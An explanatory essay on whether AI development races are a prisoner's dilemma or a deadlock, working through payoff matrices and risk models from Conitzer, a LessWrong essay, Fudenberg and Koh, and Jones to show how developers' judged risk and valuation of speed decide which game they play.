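# The deadlock objection to prisoner's dilemma accounts of AI racing

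## The prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and the claim about AI

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states develop more capable artificial intelligence as fast as they can, with less caution than they would use without rivals. People who worry about such races often call them a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better for itself by racing, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. If every developer wants mutual restraint and races only for fear of falling behind, a law or treaty that reliably catches cheats would give them all the restraint they already want.

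The deadlock objection is that some developers would rather race than join a common halt, because they think the danger is small, want the technology soon, or expect to win. Game theorists call a game between two such players deadlock. Enforcement, meaning checks on compliance with penalties for breaches, can protect a bargain that both sides want, but in a deadlock there is no such bargain.

### Two games with the same outcome

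The simplest version of either game has two players, and each picks one of two moves: race or hold back. Holding back can take many forms; for the moment let it be a pause of some fixed length. Each player then faces four possible results, and game theorists give the payoff from each a letter:

- T ("temptation") is the payoff from racing while the other player holds back.
- R ("reward") is the payoff when both hold back.
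- P ("punishment") is the payoff when both race.
- S ("sucker") is the payoff from holding back while the other player races.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the payoff order in a prisoner's dilemma as T > R > P > S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment on a game of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both fare worse if both confess than if both keep silent.

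In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as able as the best humans at every cognitive task) into this form. They oppose racing but chose these numbers to present the view of people who favour it. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

**Matrix 1. Prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0)**

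| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which means that it strictly dominates restraint. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

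Only the order of the numbers matters, and A can work all this out without knowing B's payoffs. The payoffs don't have to be selfish. They represent how a player ranks the results, for whatever reason, so a developer that races to cure diseases has a T, an R, a P and an S, just as one that races for money does.

Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S. Swapping the values of R and P in the first matrix produces it.

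**Matrix 2. Deadlock (T = 4, P = 3, R = 2, S = 0)**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

By racing, A gets 4 instead of 2 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if B races. So A races in either case, B does the same, and each gets 3. Both would do worse under a mutual pause, which gives each of them 2.

Three other games come up often in arguments about arms races and AI:

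- Stag hunt (R > T and P > S): each player holds back if sure that the other will, and races otherwise.
- Chicken (T > R > S > P): each player would like to race alone, but would sooner give way than have both race.
- Harmony (R > T and S > P): holding back is the better reply whatever the other player does.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The games differ in whether R or P is greater, but this doesn't affect a player's choice, because neither player alone can move the pair from mutual racing to mutual restraint. Someone who watches two developers race therefore cannot tell from the racing which game they are in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example. A single round of its simulated race has T = 2.4, P = 2,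 R = 1 and S = 0.6, which makes it a deadlock, and the unsafe move dominates in it just as defection does in a prisoner's dilemma.

Failed negotiations also do little to distinguish the two games. Talks can collapse because neither side trusts the other's promise, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because neither wants the deal, as in deadlock. A deadlock player may even pretend to be in a prisoner's dilemma, since it can safely say "we would stop if they would" as long as nobody can make both sides stop. Better evidence comes from how the parties respond when offered binding restraint, as in the disarmament talks of 1955.

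Whether R exceeds P determines whether the players would consent to enforcement. An inspector who detects all racing and takes 4 points from any player that races would make both players hold back in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would yield 0 instead of 4 against a restrained rival, and −2 instead of 2 against a racing one. Each player would hold back and get 3 instead of 2, so both would vote for the inspector. In deadlock, racing would yield 0 or −1, but each player would get 2 by holding back instead of the 3 it got before, so both would vote against the inspector.

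### The usual claim about AI

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' position the "classic prisoner's dilemma" because slowing down together might make AI safer, but a company or state that slowed down alone could lose to its rivals in business, strategy and technology. In a more formal treatment, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also begins from a prisoner's dilemma, a one-shot game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

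In the Axios version, whoever slows alone is defeated, which gives P > S. The remark about safety is supposed to give R > P, but it doesn't, because a developer can agree that a common slowdown would be safer and still prefer the race if the lost time or the lost prize matters more to it than the added safety. The deadlock objection applies to this inference from "safer" to "preferred by each developer".

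People on opposite sides of the policy debate use the prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a coordinated slowdown use it to argue that governments must step in, while opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence use it to argue that a moratorium would not hold. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, describes the opponents' case as essentially a prisoner's dilemma argument and answers that racing is not always the dominant strategy. The two sides disagree about whether enforcement is feasible, but neither has much reason to ask whether developers want the mutual restraint that enforcement would protect.

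The game theorist Vincent Conitzer attended a meeting in October 2026 where participants discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) recounts that one framing there was a prisoner's dilemma in which everybody would be better off if nobody pressed the button, and that some participants said outright that this framing was wrong. Conitzer then built a small model to see who was right, and found that it depends on the size of the risk. At a middling risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a low risk, pressing the button still dominates, but both players would rather both press it than neither, which makes the game a deadlock, though Conitzer does not use that word.

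Most critics of the usual claim argue that the race is a stag hunt, not that it is deadlock. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that when the chance of catastrophe is high enough, a developer would rather not build superintelligence even if it could build alone. Then R > T, the game is a stag hunt, and an agreement needs assurance (good reason for each side to believe that the other will hold back) more than it needs penalties. The essay mentions deadlock only in footnotes. Deadlock can arise at a low enough probability of doom if losing the race is less bad than winning is good, and it can arise for one side alone if that side is the favourite. The essay sets these cases aside with the remark that "nothing much interesting happens". That is fair for its own question, which is where the prisoner's dilemma gives way to the stag hunt, but these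 cases are the important ones for working out whether a particular developer would sign a particular agreement.

### The objection step by step

Set out as an argument, the deadlock objection has five premises.

1. Developers have a shared interest in a given restraint only if each of them prefers mutual restraint of that kind to mutual racing (R > P for every one of them).
2. Some developers judge the risk of racing to be so low that the safety they would gain from the restraint is worth less to them than the progress they would lose.
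3. Some developers value the early arrival of advanced AI, or victory over their rivals, so highly that they would accept even a risk they judge to be serious.
4. A developer of either sort, the one that judges the risk low or the one that prizes speed or victory, ranks mutual racing above mutual restraint (P > R).
5. The restraint would fail without at least one of these developers.

Conclusion: the developers whose participation the restraint requires have no shared interest in it, so enforcement has no common bargain to protect.

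Premise 1 is close to a definition. Even when the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lets the players' payoffs differ, it requires both players to rank R above P, so a game in which either player doesn't is not a prisoner's dilemma. Only one of premises 2 and 3 has to be true for the argument to work, and they differ enough to be discussed separately.

Premise 2 rests on a low judged risk. Judged risk is the probability or size of catastrophe that a particular developer believes, correctly or not, racing brings. A developer that badly underestimates the danger is therefore still in a deadlock according to its own beliefs. Such a developer may well have an interest in restraint that it fails to see. But developers sign agreements based on what they believe, so that interest does not help until someone points it out.

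As for premise 3, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect the reasons that advocates of racing give for wanting speed or victory. If AGI could raise economic growth, cure diseases and counteract ageing, it is better, other things equal, to have those benefits sooner. Victory matters because the winner might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and many Americans in the debate fear that an authoritarian state would gain it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay added that, for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely.

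These reasons do not fit well with the payoffs in Matrix 1, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign the advocates of racing a 3 for mutual restraint (R) and a 2 for mutual racing (P). The wish for early benefits lowers R and raises P. So does another argument on their list, that research on making AI systems behave as intended depends on having more capable systems to study, in which case a slowdown gains little safety. An advocate who took both points seriously could easily rank P above R. The advocates may be in a prisoner's dilemma, as Matrix 1 represents them, but their stated reasons do not show that they are.

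*The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* concedes that an actor which believes it will win might rationally prefer the race. It replies that nobody in a race knows who will win, so all actors, including current leaders, face expected losses and should prefer coordinated restraint. But uncertainty about who will win does not imply an expected loss. A developer that gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning may still expect to gain from racing. Its rival may be equally confident. Since they cannot both win, at least one of them is too optimistic, but both will turn down the pause. The paper also contrasts uncertain winners with "certain risks", though a developer that thinks the risk is low does not accept that the risks are certain.

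The two grounds call for different remedies. One developer might put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, while another puts it at 20 per cent but races anyway because it cannot accept a rival in charge. Convincing evidence of danger might persuade the first to stop racing. The second has already taken the danger into account, so somebody would have to change what it expects to happen if it loses.

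Premise 5 is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it. A small company far behind the leaders may prefer racing to any pause, but its preference doesn't stop the leaders from pausing if they can do so safely without it. The two-player matrices don't show this, because in a two-player game a joint pause requires both players.

### Where the objection comes from

Scholars of international relations debated this question about states long before anyone raised it about AI. By the early 1980s, some were using the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to argue that much conflict between states comes from anarchy, the absence of any authority above them, rather than from aggressive intentions. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, replied that the two games are usually inadequate models of that problem.

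Two years later, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye turned the criticism into a rule for analysts, which he credited to Wagner. Medical students are taught to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats, and in the same spirit Oye wrote, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". An analyst should ask whether the parties have any mutual interest before asking why they failed to realise it. The rule is about what to check first and is not evidence that any particular race is a deadlock, since some conflicts are not.

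Oye also argued that policy coordination cannot lead to mutual gain if even one actor prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. His examples were a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control, and a believer in economic self-sufficiency who deals with a free trader. In the AI case, if developer A has the payoffs of Matrix 1 and developer B has those of Matrix 2, both race. A would gain a point from an enforced pause and B would lose one, so only A would agree to the inspector.

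Repeated play can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in deadlock. Oye explains, following the political scientist Robert Axelrod, that players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by answering each defection with a defection of their own. The threat works because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A threat to race in response does not deter a player that prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

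Still, Oye thought payoffs could change. Governments can link issues, so that a state that loses on arms gains on something else, and they can try to change the other side's beliefs. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Whether two states are in deadlock therefore depends on their preferences on a particular issue at a particular time.

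Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, asked how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation can slow arms races that arise from different patterns of preference. They drew their examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war. They used the names of games to describe each participant's preference ordering, then combined participants to build the actual games. This approach is also useful for AI, because it lets us describe a deadlock developer facing a prisoner's dilemma developer. They excluded chicken because they considered it too unstable to be a realistic model of a race in which both sides keep defecting. But they noted that some of the excluded games can also lead to arms races when the players lack perfect information, and they counted strategic misrepresentation among the sources of uncertainty. Both points make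 it even harder to infer preferences from the existence of a race.

In *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, Lichbach (1990) started from Lewis Fry Richardson's models, in which each state's level of arms responds to its rival's. He worked out what a state's utility function must look like for the rivalry to be a prisoner's dilemma, a chicken game, a deadlock or a stag hunt. He found that one specific version of the Richardson model is compatible with the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, but not with that of chicken or a stag hunt. So even a definite model of how rivals arm may not settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock.

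### Restraint of what kind?

So far R has been the payoff from a pause, but there are many other ways to hold back, and a developer may value them very differently. Suppose a developer gives 3 to a world in which everyone must pass common safety tests, 2 to mutual racing, and 1 to an indefinite ban on more capable systems, with T fixed at 4 and S at 0. If the proposal is common tests, R is 3 and the ordering is T > R > P > S, a prisoner's dilemma. If the proposal is the ban, R is 1 and the ordering is T > P > R > S, a deadlock. A developer with fixed preferences can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over one proposal and a deadlock over another.

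According to Fortune (2026), the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A person could sign it because they hope for a pause that begins tomorrow, or sign it even though they would prefer racing to such a pause. A signature is therefore evidence that a person wants the option of slowing down, but not of how they rank any actual slowdown against the race.

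Definitions of defection also vary. In Root's model, defecting means sabotaging the other side, whereas for Axios it means refusing to slow down, so the two apply the same name to rankings of different options. Conitzer warns that the choice between pressing a button and leaving it alone is mostly a convenient abstraction, and that it becomes a sharp decision only if people define a clear red line. Oye had earlier observed that the superpowers held markedly different ideas of what counted as defection from the terms of détente.

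Both sides therefore need to specify the restraint they mean. The claim that every developer would prefer that all held back is not definitely true or false until someone adds how, and for how long. Likewise, a critic who shows that a developer would refuse an indefinite ban has established a deadlock over the ban, but not over common tests. For most developers, mutual restraint probably stops being better than the race at some point between light common rules and a complete halt. But the restraints that developers would prefer to the race may also be the ones that remove the least risk.

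## How the judged risk decides which game is played

Suppose developers are considering one specific form of restraint. The model Conitzer built after the October 2026 meeting has only one parameter, so it gives the simplest account of what a developer must believe about the danger to prefer mutual restraint over mutual racing.

Two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, and gets nothing from its rival's start. Each start also does expected damage of r to both players. Expected damage is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so r = 0.5 could mean a 50 per cent chance of losing 1 or a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. Conitzer first assumes that the damages add up, so if both players start, each suffers expected damage of 2r.

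**Matrix 3. Conitzer's game when the risks add up**

| | B holds back | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −r, 1 − r |
| **A starts** | 1 − r, −r | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r |

In the letters used so far, T = 1 − r, R = 0, P = 1 − 2r and S = −r. Starting yields 1 − r more than holding back whatever the other player does, since T − R and P − S both equal 1 − r. So starting dominates when r is below 1, and holding back dominates when r is above 1. Mutual racing beats mutual restraint when 1 − 2r is greater than 0, or r is below 1/2. The game is therefore a deadlock when r is below 1/2, a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1, and harmony when r is above 1. Conitzer works out one case of each.

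| r | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | Deadlock |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −2 | −3/2 | Harmony |

The dilemma arises at middle values of r because each player, in deciding whether to start, counts the damage to itself but ignores the equal damage to its rival. When r is 3/4, a player gains 1 by starting and does itself 3/4 in damage, so both players start. Each then suffers 3/2 in damage from the two starts, which leaves it 1/2 worse off than if neither had started. When r is 1/4, the two starts do each player only 1/2 in damage, so each still comes out ahead by 1/2, and a ban would make both worse off.

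Conitzer remarks that most people at the meeting would have put r much higher than 3/2. If they are right, the game is harmony, and a developer that presses the button hurts itself even if nobody else presses it. The companies now pursuing recursive self-improvement presumably either judge r to be lower or care about something the model leaves out.

### When a second start adds less danger

Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster, whoever starts it, or never does, and nobody knows which. A second player starting then adds no danger, so the damage is r whether one player starts or both do.

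**Matrix 4. Conitzer's game when the risks do not add up**

| | B holds back | B starts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −r, 1 − r |
| **A starts** | 1 − r, −r | 1 − r, 1 − r |

Now P is greater than S at every level of r. Once the rival has started, a player bears the damage whether or not it starts, but it gets the benefit only if it starts too. T and P both equal 1 − r. When r is below 1, both exceed R and the game is a deadlock, with T and P tied because a rival's start takes nothing from a player that has started itself. When r is above 1, both are less than R and the game is a stag hunt. At r = 3/2, for example, mutual restraint gives each player 0, mutual racing gives each −1/2, and a player that holds back alone gets −3/2.

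If the risks don't add up, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma at any level of risk. A player that estimates r at 3/4 is then in a deadlock, though it would be in a prisoner's dilemma if the risks did add up.

Other models of AI races share the feature that produces this result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that when a catastrophe would bring every player the same loss, that loss cancels out of the condition that determines when players move in a race to be first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that only the leading firm's technology determines the risk of disaster, so a second firm close behind adds no risk. They find that at low risk a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, while at high risk it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The high-risk case is a stag hunt. The low-risk case could be either a deadlock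 or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a firm develops whatever its rival does.

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants of a duplex who both like candles. The builders may have used extremely flammable materials, in which case a candle in either apartment will burn down the whole house. A tenant living there alone would not light one, but a tenant whose neighbour already burns candles gains no safety by going without. Conitzer finds it odd that two people would end up in this position, and suggests that habit might lead them there. Perhaps they always burned tiny candles without trouble, until one day the shops had only very large ones. AI developers, used to pushing ahead with weaker systems, may likewise expect one another to carry on.

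The story works only if both tenants think the danger is serious. A tenant who is fairly sure the walls are brick would rather have candles in both apartments than in neither, and a neighbour's promise to stop would not change that.

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies somewhere between the two extremes but does not work it out. It takes one more number, k, to do so. Let the damage to each player be (1 + k)r when both start, so that k = 1 gives Matrix 3 and k = 0 gives Matrix 4. Then T, R and S stay as they were, P becomes 1 − (1 + k)r, and three comparisons settle the game:

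- T > R when r is below 1.
- P > R when r is below 1/(1 + k).
- P > S when r is below 1/k.

For k between 0 and 1, the game is a deadlock when r is below 1/(1 + k), a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/(1 + k) and 1, a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 1/k, and harmony when r is above 1/k.

| k | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r below 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 | none | above 1 |
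| 0.5 | r below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| 0.1 | r below 0.91 | 0.91 to 1 | 1 to 10 | above 10 |
| 0 | r below 1 | none | above 1 | none |

The range of the prisoner's dilemma has a width of k/(1 + k). As k falls from 1 to 0, the width shrinks from 0.5 to 0, and all of the lost range becomes deadlock.

The right value of k depends on why a start might go wrong. If two projects could fail independently, the second adds nearly as much danger as the first. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster from each, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent, which makes k equal to 0.9. If both projects rely on the same flawed method, they succeed or fail together and k is close to 0. Two developers could therefore agree on the danger of a single project and still be in different games. At r = 3/4 the dividing line is k = 1/3, so a developer prefers mutual racing if it expects the second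 project to add less than a third of the first one's damage.

k could also be greater than 1. Developers may skip tests because a rival is close behind, and two hurried projects may then do more than twice the damage of one careful project. In that case there is a range in which the game is chicken. With k = 2, deadlock ends at r = 1/3, the prisoner's dilemma runs only from 1/3 to 1/2, chicken from 1/2 to 1, and harmony begins at 1. So the prisoner's dilemma has its widest range when the risks exactly add up, which happens to be the case that Conitzer considers first. Deadlock keeps shrinking as k rises, though. A developer that thinks racing itself makes the work more dangerous has more to gain from a common halt.

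### Three developers who differ only in belief

Conitzer's r combines the probability of a disaster with its size. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the LessWrong essay from August 2026, separates the two, which makes it possible to change a developer's beliefs while leaving its values alone. Its model has four quantities:

- W is the payoff from winning the race and keeping control of the resulting superintelligence.
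- L is the payoff from losing to a rival that keeps control of its own. It is negative.
- D is the payoff if the winner loses control ("doom"). It is also negative, and applies to both sides.
- p is the probability that the winner loses control.

If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. Only the winner's system matters, so p is the same whether one side builds or both do. The four payoffs are then:

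- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

As long as winning is better than losing and doom is not certain, T > P > S. Which game is played then depends only on where R, which is 0, falls in that order.

Deadlock requires P > 0. Writing |D| for the size of the doom payoff without its minus sign, this means (1 − p)(W + L)/2 > p|D|, which rearranges to

p < (W + L)/(W + L + 2|D|).

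A stag hunt requires T < 0, or (1 − p)W < p|D|, which rearranges to

p > W/(W + |D|).

Between the two limits the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

In the essay's base case, the winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so L = −W. W + L is then 0, and so is the deadlock limit, which is why deadlock doesn't come up in the main argument. Conitzer's model would behave the same way if a rival's start lowered a player's payoff by 1, as much as the player's own start raises it. P would then be −2r, and no positive risk would be low enough for deadlock.

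Losing might be less bad than winning is good, because the loser might share in the new medicines or hold many of the winner's values. Suppose W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = −9, so that defeat is half as bad, and doom nine times as bad, as victory is good. The essay also uses the factor of nine, which its author calls conservative. With these values, the deadlock limit is 0.5/18.5, or about 2.7 per cent, and the stag hunt limit is 1/10, or 10 per cent. Suppose also that three developers put p at 1, 5 and 20 per cent.

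| Judged risk p | T | R | P | S | Order | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.1575 | −0.585 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.2125 | −0.925 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.60 | −2.20 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |

Mutual racing illustrates how the figures are calculated. If nobody loses control, a developer has an even chance of getting 1 or −0.5, which averages 0.25. Doom is worth −9. A developer who puts the risk of doom at 1 per cent therefore expects 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.1575. At 5 per cent the expected payoff is 0.2375 − 0.45 = −0.2125, and at 20 per cent it is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6.

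These three developers agree about how good victory would be, how bad defeat and doom would be, and how likely each is to win. They disagree only about p, so a deadlock can reflect a disagreement about risk alone. The developer at 1 per cent is no greedier than the one at 20 per cent and cares no less about extinction. If it came to believe the higher figure, it would have the same payoffs as the other developer and want the same pause.

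A smaller change of mind would be enough, since the shared interest in a halt appears at 2.7 per cent. But if new safety research persuaded the developer that puts the risk at 5 per cent that the true figure was 2 per cent, its game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a deadlock, and it would no longer want a halt.

The game in this model is a deadlock when a developer prefers a mutual race to a mutual halt. Because the odds are even, a mutual race is worth the average of building alone and watching the rival build alone, so P = (T + S)/2. A developer therefore prefers the race if, compared with a mutual halt, it would gain more from being the only builder than it would lose if its rival were the only builder. At a judged risk of 1 per cent, it would gain 0.90 and lose 0.585, so it prefers the race and the game is a deadlock. At 5 per cent, it would gain 0.50 and lose 0.925, so it prefers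 the halt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the perceived cost of losing control decides whether two states race or pause, but it gives both states the same cost and leaves differing beliefs to future work. The LessWrong payoffs make it simple to combine the beliefs of two developers who disagree in one matrix. Here developer A puts the risk at 1 per cent and developer B at 20 per cent.

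**Matrix 5. A developer at 1 per cent (A) and a developer at 20 per cent (B)**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.585, −1.00 |
| **A races** | 0.90, −2.20 | 0.1575, −1.60 |

A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but since A will race, B gets −2.20 by holding back and −1.60 by racing. B therefore races too, even though it believes the race will be disastrous for everyone, including itself. B would accept an enforced halt, because 0 is better than −1.60, but A would refuse, because 0 is worse than 0.1575.

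If A, which puts the risk at 1 per cent, is replaced by the developer that puts it at 5 per cent, both developers accept the halt. Of the three possible pairs, this is the only one with a shared interest in stopping. If the true risk is 20 per cent, the race that A insists on is worth −1.60 to A as well, but A will still turn down the halt.

So far each developer has assigned the same p to itself and its rival, but a company may well trust its own engineers more. Suppose a developer thinks it would have a 1 per cent chance of losing control if it won, but its rival would have a 20 per cent chance. Its T is then 0.90, as for the first developer in the table, and its S is −2.20, as for the third. Its P is the average of the two, −0.65. This gives T > R > P > S, which is a prisoner's dilemma. To be in deadlock, a developer must therefore be fairly relaxed about its rival winning, as well as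 confident in its own safety work. A developer that races because it considers its rivals reckless should, on these numbers, welcome a halt that also binds them.

The result also depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause doom. In a reply to a commenter, the essay's author accepted that harmony could cover the whole upper part of the range if a loser's system could cause doom too. Suppose that, when both sides build, each system has an independent chance p of causing doom. The deadlock limit in the example then falls from 2.7 to about 1.4 per cent. The developer at 1 per cent is still in a deadlock and the one at 5 per cent is still in a prisoner's dilemma, but the one at 20 per cent now holds back whatever its rival does.

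### How much room is there for deadlock?

The essay sets the deadlock zone aside as uninteresting. This is partly justified, because with W = 1 and L = −0.5 the zone narrows quickly as doom gets worse.

| Doom compared with victory | Deadlock below | Stag hunt above |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as victory is good | 20% | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 7.7% | 25% |
| 9 times as bad | 2.7% | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 0.25% | 1% |

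If doom is 99 times as bad as victory is good, which the author finds plausible, a developer prefers the race only if it judges the risk to be below about one in 400. The developer that puts the risk at 1 per cent would then no longer prefer to race. But a commenter on the essay suggested that victory could be at least as good as doom is bad for someone who would use it to shape the whole future according to their own values. Such a developer could judge the risk to be 15 per cent and still be in a deadlock.

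The stag hunt limit, which interests the author more, shrinks at nearly the same rate. Throughout the table, deadlock covers between a quarter and two-fifths of the risk levels at which a developer would build alone. If the deadlock zone is too narrow to matter, so is most of the prisoner's dilemma zone, which is hardly wider.

The author's model also has only one round. When developers can watch each other and respond, the deadlock limit becomes the more important of the two. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

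The analysis starts with equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current state of the race. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium but racing by everyone is not. The boundary between low and intermediate risk is the point where mutual pacing and mutual racing are worth the same to each firm (R = P).

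Fudenberg and Koh then allow strategies that depend on the whole history of play. They show that, as long as the risk never exceeds a certain ceiling, two equally advanced firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each gets at least as much from pacing as from mutual racing at every level of capability they will reach. The firms sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, which fits Oye's point about threats in repeated play. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Shortening the delay makes pacing easier to sustain when risk is intermediate, but makes no difference when risk is below that range, because no equilibrium then sustains pacing at any delay.

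The low-risk zone in this model can also be large. Suppose the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The zone's upper boundary is then the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. If profits grow by 4 per cent a year when both firms race and by 2 per cent when both pace, each firm prefers the race at any annual risk of disaster below 2 per cent. Over twenty years, an annual risk of 2 per cent adds up to a chance of about one in three. The boundary is this high because a firm in the model loses only its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took wider losses into account.

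The width of the zone matters less than whether anyone's beliefs fall inside it, because beliefs about AI risk are not spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who gave a probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, so at least about one researcher in twenty must have answered 0. Someone who puts the risk at 0 is in a deadlock however bad doom would be, provided that losing is less bad than winning is good.

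*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey in which between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. These respondents would be in a stag hunt under the example's values. Well-known researchers disagree even more sharply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

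So every zone in the example contains some experts. But few of them decide what a leading company builds, and they answered a question about AI in general, whereas p is the chance that the winner of a particular race loses control. The essay's author argues that most people who do make those decisions take doom seriously enough for an agreement to be feasible, and cites the heads of four companies. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 per cent or more, which puts them at or above the stag hunt limit in the example. Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. A developer could truthfully say that its risk is not zero whether it put that risk at 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

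## How valuing speed or victory changes the ranking

Two developers can agree on the risk and still rank a race and a halt differently, because they want different things from AI. Suppose the heads of two companies both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. One is old and hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing within a few years, while the other is young, healthy and happy to wait. The older one may prefer a race to a long halt, and the younger one may prefer the halt, without either being wrong about the danger.

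### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, both figures chosen for illustration. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. But as people get richer, the value of a year of life rises faster than their consumption, and they should stop using the AI once that value reaches ten times their yearly consumption.

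How soon the society should stop depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption declines, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The society should then stop once consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and the society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If each year of use carries a 2 per cent risk instead of 1 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent of consumption and the society should never start.

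Jones also considers a one-time choice between adopting the AI, with an immediate risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Adopting is better only if the risk is below a cut-off. If we treat adoption as mutual racing and refusal as a permanent mutual halt, P equals R at the cut-off, and anyone who judges the risk to be lower prefers mutual racing to the halt.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
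|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
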